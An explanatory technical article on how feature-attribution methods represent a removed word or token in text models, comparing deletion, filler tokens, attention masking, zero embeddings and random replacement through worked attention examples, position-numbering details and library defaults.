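# Representing an absent word or token when explaining text models

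## What does it mean to take a word away from a text model?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the sentence. Many methods compute these numbers by taking a word away, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. The model must still receive some input, so these methods need a rule, called the removal method, for what input to give it when a word is taken away.

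A sentiment classifier returns the probability that a text is positive and the probability that it is negative. Suppose it gives "not a good film" a 0.92 probability of being negative (all the numbers in this example are invented). The obvious way to measure how much "not" mattered is to delete it and run the classifier on "a good film". If the probability of negative falls to 0.04, "not" gets a score of 0.88, which is about what most people would have guessed. Deleting "good" instead leaves "not a film", which makes a different complaint rather than just removing the praise. The classifier will still return a probability, and we can still subtract it from 0.92, but it is much less clear what the difference measures.

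### What the model receives

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that is still used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of just over 30,000 entries. Each entry has an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers learned in training, and the model computes with these embeddings. Each token also has a position, which gives the model the word order. Deleting the first token moves every later token up one place.

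Positions exchange information through attention. For each position the model computes a weight on every token available to it, and then takes a weighted sum. In the notation of Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the weight on token i is

λ_i = softmax(q · k_i / √d)

and the output is the sum of λ_i v_i over all tokens. Here q is a vector for the position that collects the information, k_i is a vector that determines how well token i matches q, v_i is the content that token i passes on, and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax makes the weights add up to one. So if something stops token i from getting any weight, its share goes to the others.

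In an encoder model such as BERT, every position attends to the whole text. In a decoder model such as Llama or GPT-2, which predicts the next token from left to right, a position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Vocabularies can include special tokens that writers don't type. BERT was trained to predict words hidden by a mask token. An unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary cannot represent, and a padding token fills short texts up to a common length. People have used all three as filler tokens, which take the place of a removed word.

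### Leave-one-out

The simplest score of this kind is leave-one-out:

a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's importance as the fall in the model's confidence when that word is removed. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. A negative score means that the word lowered the model's confidence in that label, and a score near zero means that removing the word made little difference. Computing the scores this way takes one extra run of the model per word, so the paper approximates them from gradients, which takes a single forward and backward pass.

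The method is still used. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, applies this formula to written narratives. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies the same idea to text a model generates, removing one earlier word and comparing the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it. An earlier word counts as a "pivot" if removing it changes the most likely next token and the change involves the token the model actually wrote.

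These studies track different outputs but have the same structure. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it condenses the changes into a score. The leave-one-out formula specifies how to condense the changes, since it removes one token at a time and takes the difference, but it doesn't specify how to remove the token.

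### Why no word is neutral

A model is a function of complete inputs, so it is not defined for a text with a gap in it. Covert and colleagues therefore define a second function, F, which takes the input and the set of features to keep. F must ignore everything outside that set, and it must agree with the model when the set contains every feature. Choosing a removal method means choosing an F. Blurring a patch of a photograph violates the first condition, because the blurred patch still depends on what was there. But many other methods satisfy both conditions, and the usual ones for text all seem to.

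Text models accept inputs of any length, so anyone can delete a token and run the model on the rest, but nobody can do this without changing something else as well. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) counts omitting words from a tokenized sequence among the things that one often cannot do. I think most practitioners would call that too strong if taken literally, since the deletion itself is possible.

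With other kinds of data, people replace a missing value with a default, such as grey for a pixel or the average for a number. Even these defaults can distort a model's prediction. Sridhar and colleagues show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, then switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image and the tumour is still in plain view. Text is harder because vocabulary entries don't lie on a scale with a middle, as brightness and blood pressure do. The number that a tokenizer assigns to "film" is only a label, and the number halfway between two labels is the label of some unrelated word. Embeddings can be averaged, but the resulting vector need not belong to any word. The choice of replacement can therefore be improvised. In their own language experiments, Sridhar and colleagues replace each removed word with the made-up string UNKWORDS.

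The main options, applied to the example sentence, look like this:

| Removal method | Without "not" | Without "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | a good film | not a film |
| Filler token | MASK a good film (or UNK, or PAD) | not a MASK film (or UNK, or PAD) |
| Attention masking | not a good film, but no other position attends to "not" | not a good film, but no other position attends to "good" |
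| Zero embedding | 0 a good film, where 0 is a vector of zeros | not a 0 film |
| Random-token replacement | harbour a good film | not a harbour film |
| Infilling (a likely word) | such a good film | not a bad film |

In the last row, "Not a bad film" is mild praise, so the probability of negative would fall sharply and "good" would get a large score. If the likely word had been "great", the score would have been close to zero.

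In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.979 for "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowers the probability to 0.890, while "a" gives 0.977 and "not" gives 0.457. The comma's measured effect is therefore 0.089, 0.002 or 0.522, depending on the replacement. Kim and colleagues weight each candidate by how likely it is in that position, and "not" is unlikely there.

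Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistently with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values that feature could take, given the features that remain. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) relays the objection from causal theory that removing a feature is an intervention, which should break the link between the stand-in and the words around it, whereas this averaging relies on that link. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement because it doesn't specify whether "without the word" means not knowing the word or cutting it out of the process.

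### Erasure, and three readings of it

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, is an influential early source for this approach in language processing. They erased parts of a model's representation at several levels and measured how much worse the model did. At the finest level, they set single dimensions of word embeddings to 0. With GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, one of the 50 dimensions dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another became dominant, and both tracked word frequency.

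They then did the same with whole words, on movie-review sentences and three recurrent networks (an older design that processes a text one word at a time). A word's score is the relative change in the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label, when the word is erased. For their best network, "masterpiece" scored highest, at 104, meaning that erasing it made the loss roughly a hundred times larger. The printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but the reported scores only make sense if an increase in loss counts as positive. Negative scores mark words that mislead the model. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90, so erasing it cut the loss to a tenth. Li and colleagues also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips a decision, and tried it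 on hotel reviews.

The original erasure paper states that an erased dimension is set to 0, but it describes words only as "erased" or "removed", without specifying what the network receives in their place. Later papers have interpreted this in three ways. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes the method as taking the word out of the input sequence, while *Exclusion and Inclusion* (2020) describes it as replacing the word's vector with zeros. Kim and colleagues also read it as replacement by zero, but entry 0 in their tokenizer is the padding token, so their "zero erasure" replaces the word with padding.

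### Testing an explanation by removal

Removing words is also a way to check existing explanations. The standard reference is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens, for pairs of short sentences, to 4,761, for articles on medical trials. The benchmark tests rationales. A rationale is the subset of input tokens presented in an explanation as the reason for an output.

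A rationale can be good in two quite different senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task, since the nicer-looking heatmaps go with correct answers, and yet every heatmap would be false as an account of the model. Comparing rationales with human annotations measures plausibility. For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues use two differences in probability:

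comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the supposed reasons are removed. Sufficiency is confusingly named because a low score is good. A low score means the supposed reasons alone nearly reproduce the original output.

In the earlier example, the model scores "not a good film" at 0.92 negative. Suppose it scores "not good" at 0.90 and "a film" at 0.52. With deletion, the rationale {not, good} then has comprehensiveness 0.92 − 0.52 = 0.40 and sufficiency 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. One would hope for this pattern of high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The rationale {a, film} has the reverse, with comprehensiveness 0.02 and sufficiency 0.40.

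Attribution methods score tokens but don't select a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens by score, compute both measures for each, and average the results. On movie reviews with a BERT-based classifier, they tested LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. LIME reached 0.187 on comprehensiveness and 0.093 on sufficiency, while random scores got 0.058 and 0.330, so both measures distinguish LIME from random scoring. The measures also require removing nearly all of the text in some cases. The average review has 774 tokens, so keeping 1% means running the classifier on about eight of them.

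Both formulas have the same gap as leave-one-out, because they don't specify how to remove the rationale. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes this explicit by including a Replace function in the definitions. The same function can be used both to produce the scores and to test them. This is reasonable because a score is a claim about what would happen without the token, and the direct way to check it is to remove the token. But an explanation made by deleting words may have an advantage on a test that deletes words, and a poor result may reflect a mismatch between two removal methods even when the explanation is fine. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing results only under identical perturbations.

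Huang and Chan run versions of these tests on Llama and Mistral, two families of decoder models newer than the models the tests were first used on. They zero out embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores, and compare each change in the model's output with the change caused by an input made entirely of zeros. Zeros therefore represent both a missing word and an input with no text at all.

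### Inputs the model never met

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the model learned from. Training never shaped the model's output on such an input, so the output may depend more on arbitrary details of the model's setup than on anything the model learned.

Hase and colleagues give a simple example of why this matters for attribution. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every altered input is then a lone mask token, which never occurred in the dictionary, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on things like the random starting weights. If that output is 0.9 positive, no positive word can score above 0.1, while a negative word can score up to 0.9. Someone reading the heatmaps would conclude that the classifier is far more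 sensitive to negative words. A different random seed could reverse the pattern.

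## What does each removal method do inside the model?

A transformer, the design that BERT, Llama and GPT-2 share, moves information between tokens only through attention. One attention computation is therefore enough to show most of the difference between the removal methods. Every layer runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. Take a single head, with invented numbers, that attends to three tokens: "not", "good" and "film". Before the softmax divides by the total, each token has an unnormalised weight, which is the exponential of its score q · k_i / √d. Let these weights be 5 for "not", 3 for "good" and 2 for "film". In a real model the values v_i are vectors, but single numbers will do here: −2 for "not", +2 for "good" and 0 for "film". The head's output is then

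(5 × −2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (5 + 3 + 2) = −0.4

Suppose a higher output counts as evidence for a positive review. The leave-one-out score of "not" is −0.4 minus the head's output after "not" is removed, which depends on the removal method.

### Attention masking

Attention masking cuts the weight of "not" to 0, while the other two tokens keep their weights and positions:

(3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (3 + 2) = 1.2

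The score of "not" is −0.4 − 1.2 = −1.6. Its contribution to the original output was half of the attention times −2, or −1.0. The other −0.6 comes from renormalisation, which raises the attention on "good" from 30% to 60% and its contribution from 0.6 to 1.2. The score therefore combines the effect of the content of "not" with the effect of the attention it took from the other tokens.

In their supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, Hase and colleagues describe the operation as multiplying the attention weights by a mask of ones and zeros, then rescaling them to add up to 1. Libraries usually get the same result in one step. For example, Hugging Face's code for RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained by Facebook, adds a mask value to each attention score before the softmax. For a hidden token this value is a very large negative number, so the softmax gives the token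 a weight of practically zero and rescales the others to add up to 1.

Some descriptions don't mention the rescaling. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines attention masking as setting the removed tokens' attention weights to 0. Doing only that to the final weights would make the head return 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, and "not" would score −1.0.

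The general formula is short. Write o for the head's output on the full text, a_i for the removed token's share of the attention and v_i for its value. With rescaling,

new output − o = a_i (o − v_i) / (1 − a_i)

For "not" this is 0.5 × 1.6 / 0.5 = 1.6, as before. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026), a study of which image tokens a multimodal model can discard, analyses removal in the same way. The change depends on the share of attention removed and on how far the removed value lies from the head's output. A token can therefore get a lot of attention and still score close to zero if its value is close to what the head would return without it.

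The same study points out that the scores of single tokens don't generally determine the effect of removing several together, because all the removed tokens share one rescaling. In the toy head, masking "not" alone raises the output by 1.6, and masking "good" alone lowers it by about 1.03. Masking both leaves only "film" and raises the output by 0.4, to 0, whereas the two separate effects add up to a rise of 0.57. This matters for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove many tokens together.

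Whether rescaling makes the disturbance smaller or larger depends on the tokens. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports that rescaling the kept weights can substantially reduce the number of tokens needed to preserve a model's answer when the relevant facts sit in a long text. Rescaling helps when the kept and discarded tokens have similar average values. In the toy head those averages are 1.2 and −2, and rescaling increases the disturbance from 1.0 to 1.6. In real text, rescaling after removing a negation could plausibly have the same effect, since a negation opposes the words around it.

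Masking can be partial. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes AtMan, an attribution method that alters the attention scores before the softmax and measures the effect on the output. If such a change lowered the weight of "not" from 5 to 2.5, the head would return about 0.13, which is between its outputs for the full text and the fully masked text.

Attention masking also has to apply in every layer. If "good" could attend to "not" in the first layer, its vector would carry some information about "not" into later layers, even if "not" were masked there. The masked token still has a vector in each layer, but usually nothing uses it. For example, RoBERTa computes its summary of a text from the vector at the first position. A classifier that averaged the vectors of all positions would also have to leave out the masked token's vector.

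### Deletion and position numbers

Deletion also leaves "not" with no weight, and it shortens the sequence by one token. If we ignore positions, the toy head returns 1.2 again. But "good" and "film" each move one place earlier. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so both words enter the first layer as slightly different vectors, with different keys and values. If the shift raised the weight of "good" from 3 to 4, the head would return 8 / 6 = 1.33, and the score of "not" would be −1.73 instead of −1.6.

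According to Hase and colleagues, the only difference between attention masking and deletion is that masking leaves the position vectors of the remaining tokens unchanged and deletion doesn't. If the positions matched, the two methods would be identical. Each remaining token would start from the same vector and attend to the same other tokens, so its output from the first layer would be the same, and likewise for every later layer.

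So it matters whether a library numbers positions before or after taking the mask into account, and this varies between models and even between ways of calling the same model.

BERT numbers positions consecutively, whatever the tokens are, but RoBERTa skips padding tokens when counting. Facebook's source code for RoBERTa, the Hugging Face version, and vLLM, a newer library for running models at scale, all follow this rule. The attention mask does not affect the count. Hiding "not" with the mask therefore leaves "good" and "film" in their original positions, but replacing "not" with the padding token moves them one position earlier, as deletion does.

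GPT-2 is less predictable because its position numbers depend on which function is called. In the forum thread *Batch generation with GPT2*, the programmer who added support for padded batches explains that the model used to number every token from 0, including padding. Two padding tokens followed by a, b and c were numbered 0 to 4, when a, b and c should have been 0, 1 and 2. The fix calculates the numbers from the attention mask, but only in the function that generates text. A plain forward pass, which returns probabilities for a given text, still counts padding unless the user supplies position numbers. Llama models in the same library have had the same difference between generation and forward passes. The generation convention was still current in August 2026, when a *Bug Report* about padded inputs set the position numbers by hand to match it.

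The table shows the position numbers after each way of removing "not" from "not good film". The numbers start at 0 and leave out start markers and RoBERTa's fixed offset.

| Model | What happens to "not" | Position of "good" | Position of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing (full text) | 1 | 2 |
| Any | Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| BERT | Attention masking | 1 | 2 |
| BERT | Padding token in its place | 1 | 2 |
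| RoBERTa | Attention masking | 1 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | Padding token in its place | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2, plain forward pass | Attention masking | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-2, text generation | Attention masking | 0 | 1 |

In GPT-2, masking a word is the same as deleting it when the model generates text, but not when one reads the probabilities directly. Two people following the same written description could therefore get different scores. Supplying the position numbers explicitly avoids this discrepancy.

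Position numbers can affect the output a great deal. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, a Hugging Face forum post, wangkuiyi put four extra tokens in front of "Hello, my dog is cute" and hid them with the mask. GPT-2 had continued the original prompt with a sensible sentence about a puppy, but now it repeated "hello" over and over. The reply attributed this to the position numbers, which the extra tokens had raised by four. This is one prompt, and a shift of four with nothing visible before it is more drastic than the effect of removing a word mid-sentence. But it shows that a token can change the output even when no other token attends to it.

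Masking keeps positions fixed but leaves a gap in the numbering, whereas a text shortened by deletion is numbered like any other text of its length. Keeping positions fixed therefore doesn't necessarily make masking the gentler method. Models such as Llama encode the distance between tokens instead of adding a vector for each absolute position. In these models, deletion changes the distance only between tokens on opposite sides of the removed word.

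### Removing a word from the text or from the list of tokens

So far, deletion has meant removing a token from the token list. One can also delete the word from the text and run the tokenizer again, which may change how the remaining text is tokenized.

GPT-2's tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the token, so "good" at the start of a text and "good" after another word are different vocabulary entries with different embeddings. Deleting the first token of "Not good" leaves the "good" with a space, whereas tokenizing the text "good" gives the one without a space.

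Deleting one token from a word that spans several can change the word's meaning. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". Token-by-token leave-one-out will at some point delete "un", leaving "watch" and "able", which together read as praise. Deleting the whole word removes all three tokens. Deleting "un" from the text and tokenizing again may produce a single token for "watchable", an input that differs from the other two.

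Hase and colleagues split each text at its spaces, tokenize every word separately and join the results, so removing one word can't change the tokens of another. For some models, though, the full text itself would no longer have its usual tokens.

The effect is easiest to measure in models of DNA, because DNA has no spaces. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, examine two models that read stretches of 512 DNA letters. To remove a letter, the usual test replaces it with N, the symbol for an unknown one. HyenaDNA has one token per letter, so it receives 513 tokens however many letters have become N. DNABERT-2 uses a tokenizer that merges common runs of letters into single tokens, much as tokenizers for text do, and an N in the middle of a run breaks it up. Han and Kim averaged the token counts over 20 random sequences:

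| Letters replaced with N | DNABERT-2 tokens | HyenaDNA tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111.5 | 513 |
| 20 | 142.3 | 513 |
| 50 | 186.2 | 513 |
| 100 | 253.1 | 513 |
| 300 | 445.9 | 513 |
| 512 | 514.0 | 513 |

Removing 20 letters gives DNABERT-2 28% more tokens to process, and removing 300 gives it four times as many as it started with. The test is meant to measure the effect of losing evidence, but for DNABERT-2 it also measures the effects of a longer token sequence and of the surviving letters being split into unfamiliar pieces.

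Han and Kim argue that this side effect shrinks the differences between attribution methods because it doesn't depend on the order in which letters are replaced. That seems only partly right, because they also note that the token count depends on which letters are replaced. By a rough calculation, the difference could be large. The unaltered sequence has about 4.7 letters per token, so 20 adjacent letters cover roughly four tokens. Replacing them with 20 Ns, each its own token, adds about 16 tokens, compared with the 31 in the table. So an attribution method that highlights one compact stretch would disturb the input less than one that highlights scattered letters, even if both were equally accurate about the model.

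Han and Kim point to a 2026 comparison by Kurth and colleagues, which altered the input to a DNABERT-2 model token by token and the input to a convolutional network letter by letter, while keeping the number of altered letters equal in each round. Comparisons on ordinary text need the same control when the models' tokenizers split words differently.

### Filler tokens

A filler token keeps the length of the sequence and, apart from the padding token in RoBERTa, the position numbers. But it has a learned embedding, and therefore a key and a value, so it takes some of the attention and passes something on. If the filler that replaces "not" has weight 2 and value −0.5, the head returns

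(2 × −0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (2 + 3 + 2) = 0.71

and the score of "not" is −1.11. That is about 30% smaller than the score under attention masking, although nothing about "not" has changed.

The size of this effect depends on the filler. BERT learned its mask token's embedding while predicting hidden words, so the mask token should do more than fill a position. Its position gathers information from the surrounding words, and from the second layer on, other tokens can attend to the result. A mask token between "not a" and "film" may well represent something like a prediction of the missing adjective. The unknown token has no such role. Kim and colleagues tested the unknown token but left out the mask token because the mask token never appears during classifier training.

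Programs normally hide the padding token with the attention mask, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* introduces as an optional argument for processing several texts together. If a user replaces "not" with the padding token and forgets the mask, the RoBERTa code treats every token as visible. The other words then attend to a token that was always hidden from them during the model's usual training.

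If the attention mask hides the padding token, its embedding doesn't affect the other tokens. In BERT, the result is the same as attention masking. In RoBERTa, where padding shifts the later tokens one position earlier, it is the same as deletion. Replacing a word with padding can therefore mean three different operations, depending on the model and the mask.

GPT-2 has no padding token, so people commonly use its end-of-text token instead. That token marks the end of a document, which doesn't normally come in the middle of a sentence, so it is out of place there if the model can attend to it.

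Han and Kim show that a filler can itself contribute to a model's score, using classifiers trained to recognise DNA sequences that a particular protein binds to. For the protein CTCF, a sequence made entirely of the filler N still scored 0.596, above the threshold for predicting binding. When they replaced the letters that the attributions ranked highest with N, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 letters, then rose to 0.767 after 128. The score should not rise as more letters become N if N represents an absence of evidence. For the protein MAX, the all-N sequence scored 0.032, so the same filler was harmless. Running a model once on an input made only of fillers is a quick way to check whether the filler raises the score by itself.

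### When "zero" means the padding token

Papers that compare removal methods often include one called "zero". This can mean replacing the embedding with a vector of zeros, or replacing the token with token number 0, BERT's padding token, as in the "zero erasure" of Kim and colleagues.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reran that paper's comparison of removal methods. Their introduction describes replacing a token's embedding with zeros, but the experiment labelled "zero" inserts the padding token. The "zero" results in both papers are actually results for padding.

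Replacing a word with the padding token is the same as replacing its embedding with zeros if the padding token's embedding is a zero vector, as it sometimes is. In PyTorch's standard embedding layer, *Embedding*, the padding entry starts as zeros by default, and gradients from the lookup don't update it. A small classifier built from scratch may well keep this default. If the recurrent and convolutional classifiers that Kim and colleagues tested did, "zero erasure" used a true zero vector in those models but not in BERT.

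In BERT-style models the padding embedding isn't zero. The Hugging Face code for RoBERTa sets the padding row to zero, then overwrites the whole embedding table with small random numbers. The forum thread *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?* gives another cause. The layer that predicts words during pretraining also uses the embedding table, so training changes the padding row through that layer, even though the embedding lookup never does.

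In RoBERTa the mix-up also affects positions. A padding token shifts the later words to earlier positions, but a zeroed embedding doesn't, because the code numbers all positions consecutively when it receives embeddings directly.

Token 0 is not always padding either. In GPT-2's vocabulary it is "!", so code carried over from BERT that replaces words with 0 will replace them with exclamation marks. The GPT-2 user who put four extra tokens in front of a prompt had used token 0, and the printed output began with four exclamation marks.

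### Zero embedding

With an actual zero embedding, the length and the position numbers don't change, and "not" still has a place in the attention. A key of zeros gives a score of 0, whatever the query is, and the exponential of 0 is 1. The value is zero too. So the head returns

(1 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 0) / (1 + 3 + 2) = 1.0

and the score of "not" is −1.4. The zero token adds nothing, but it takes a sixth of the attention, and this pulls the output towards zero.

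The strength of that pull depends on the overall scale of the original weights, which otherwise has no effect. Dividing all three by ten, to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doesn't change the head's output on the full text (−0.4) or with "not" masked (1.2), because only the proportions matter. But the zero token's weight is fixed at 1, so it now takes two thirds of the attention. The head returns 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, and the score of "not" shrinks from −1.4 to −0.8. Two heads that behave identically on real text can therefore respond very differently to a zero vector.

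This calculation is close to what happens in the first layer of a model such as Llama, which adds no position vector to the embeddings and has no constant terms in the steps that compute keys and values. But the zeroed position's query is also zero, so it attends equally to all the tokens available to it and takes in the average of their values. From the second layer on, it holds a rough summary of the text that other tokens can attend to.

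In BERT and RoBERTa, the model still gets a nonzero input when a word's vector is set to zero. The code adds a position vector and a vector that marks which part of the input the token belongs to, then rescales the sum to a standard spread. An ordinary token's vector is mostly a mix of word and position. A zeroed word's vector contains only the position and the marker, rescaled to about the same size as any other token's vector. The input therefore shows that there is a token at, say, place 3, but not which word it is. This may be part of the reason Hase and colleagues found that BERT lost noticeably more accuracy with zero vectors than with mask tokens.

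Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one, can also use zeros as the reference. The same mechanics apply there.

### Random-token replacement

A random token leaves the length and the position numbers alone and gives the model an ordinary vocabulary entry, with an embedding that training has usually shaped. What it does to the head depends on the draw. Suppose three draws for the place of "not" are "harbour" (weight 1, value 0), "terrible" (weight 4, value −3) and "lovely" (weight 4, value +3):

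| Draw | Output of the head | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| harbour | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| terrible | −0.67 | +0.27 |
| lovely | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| Average over the three | 0.78 | −1.18 |

With "terrible", the score even changes sign, so "not" seems to have made the text more positive. A single draw is therefore close to useless. The score has to be averaged over many draws, and each draw takes one run of the model.

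The average also depends on the source of the replacement tokens. BERT's vocabulary includes fragments that continue a word and entries that the original training never used, so drawing evenly from it will often insert a token that could not appear there in ordinary text. Drawing from a corpus gives mostly common words and punctuation. Infilling also puts an ordinary token in the position, so it works the same way inside the model as random replacement, but it favours words that fit there.

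Han and Kim's DNA classifiers show that random replacement and a filler can give very different results on the same model. For each protein, they compared real binding sites with sequences made up entirely of N and with sequences of random letters. For CTCF, the real sites scored 0.797 on average, all Ns 0.596 and random letters 0.303, so random letters look like the better stand-in for absence. For the protein TBP, the real sites scored 0.745, all Ns 0.187 and random letters 0.983. The whole sequence therefore raises the TBP classifier's score by 0.56 if N stands for absence, but lowers it by 0.24 if random letters do. Han and Kim take the high score for random letters as a sign that the classifier never needed the binding site, which the all-N test alone would not have revealed.

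## Which removal methods do common explanation tools use?

Most people who explain a text model use a library, and they get its default removal method unless they change it. Much of this work is done with four Python libraries. LIME is the tool from the ERASER comparison. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a token over many combinations of the other tokens. Captum is PyTorch's explanation library, and Inseq specialises in models that generate text. The table gives the defaults in their 2025 releases, which may differ in later ones.

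| Tool | Setting | Default for a removed unit | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, `LimeTextExplainer` | `bow`, `mask_string` | Deletes every occurrence of the word | With `bow=False`, writes UNKWORDZ, or a string the user picks, over a single occurrence |
| SHAP, `maskers.Text` | `mask_token`, `collapse_mask_token` | The tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if it has none | Another string; one stand-in for a whole run of removed tokens |
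| Captum, `TextTokenInput` | `baselines` | Token number 0 | Another token |
| Captum, `TextTemplateInput` | `baselines` | Empty text, which amounts to deletion | Any replacement text |
| Inseq, `occlusion` | baseline tokens | The unknown token | Other methods, including ReAgent (plausible words) and value zeroing |

The same default can have different effects on different models. For BERT, SHAP replaces each removed token with a mask token, so the length stays the same. Llama has no mask token, so SHAP inserts "..." instead, and by default it uses a single "..." for several removed tokens in a row, which shortens the text. Captum's default replacement, token 0, is the unknown token in Llama 2 but an exclamation mark in Llama 3 and GPT-2. Llama 3 has no unknown token, so anyone running Inseq's occlusion on it should check what the library inserted.

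When LIME deletes a word, it keeps the spaces on both sides, so deleting "good" from "not a good film" leaves two spaces before "film". BERT's tokenizer ignores the extra space, but GPT-2's turns it into an additional token. LIME can instead replace the word with the string UNKWORDZ, which isn't in the vocabulary of the usual models, so their tokenizers split it into several tokens.

Value zeroing, one of the alternatives in Inseq, amounts to attention masking without the rescaling.

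### What access allows

Someone who has a model's weights can use any of the removal methods. A user of a commercial interface that only takes and returns text can delete or replace words, but can't mask attention, zero embeddings or fix position numbers, because those all happen inside the model. Typing the name of a special token rarely helps, because providers usually treat it as ordinary characters. The provider also tokenizes the altered text from scratch, so the user can't prevent the neighbouring words from being split differently.

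Access also limits what one can measure after the removal. The simplest quantity is the log-probability of the original output, computed by feeding the model that output word for word. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post from when GPT-5 was current, reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned no log-probabilities and that GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens. A short list of tokens misses the most interesting cases, because if removing a sentence makes the original answer very improbable, the answer drops off the list and the user learns only that the effect was large.

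Without access to probabilities, one can compare the output text before and after the removal. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested five ways to score this comparison, including similarity between embeddings and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. The rank correlations between the resulting token rankings and those from log-probabilities were 0.43 to 0.58 for a small summarization model and 0.44 to 0.47 for a question-answering model. So text-only access changes the explanation a good deal even when the removal method stays the same.

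In the automated tests, log-probability explanations held up best across the different ways of scoring the output, and the researchers recommend them where they are available. In their user study, however, 57% of 88 machine-learning practitioners thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, against 35% for log-probabilities. The researchers conclude that having only text access may sometimes be no disadvantage. But the participants saw only highlighted articles and summaries, so their answers show how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were to the model.

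### The unit of removal

The unit removed can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole retrieved passage. Removing larger units usually leaves more natural text. In the review "The film was long. It was not good. I left early.", removing "not" reverses the second sentence, and removing "good" leaves it unfinished. Removing the whole second sentence leaves "The film was long. I left early.", which someone could easily have written. But removing the first sentence instead leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. Retrieved passages come closest to being independent, because a system that retrieves four documents could have retrieved three.

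A larger unit gives a coarser explanation, though. A high score for a 200-word passage doesn't show which fact in it mattered. Also, if two passages contain the answer, removing either one may change nothing, and leave-one-out then gives both a score near zero.

Mindful Modeler describes a Captum tutorial that treats a multi-token place name as one unit and replaces it with other place names. The sentence stays plausible, but the score measures the effect of naming this place instead of another, whereas deletion would measure the effect of naming a place at all.

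### MExGen and long contexts

MExGen, proposed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, combines units of different sizes in one explanation. It was designed for summarization and for questions about a supplied text, where removing every token in turn would take thousands of model runs. MExGen first splits the text into sentences and scores them by dropping them one at a time or a few together. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and scores again, keeping the rest of the text in whole sentences. For a hypothetical article of 100 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on words takes 2,000 runs. Scoring the sentences one at a time takes 100 runs. If the top three sentences are then split into words, scoring the remaining 97 sentences and the 60 words takes another 157.

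In their example, the context says that Beyoncé was "Born and raised in Houston" and the question asks where she was born. When that part is removed, the model answers that the information isn't in the context, and the similarity to the original answer falls to 0.01. When only "and raised" is removed, the model answers "She was born in Houston", which is still correct, but the similarity falls to 0.4. The score for those two words therefore reflects the wording of the answer more than its content.

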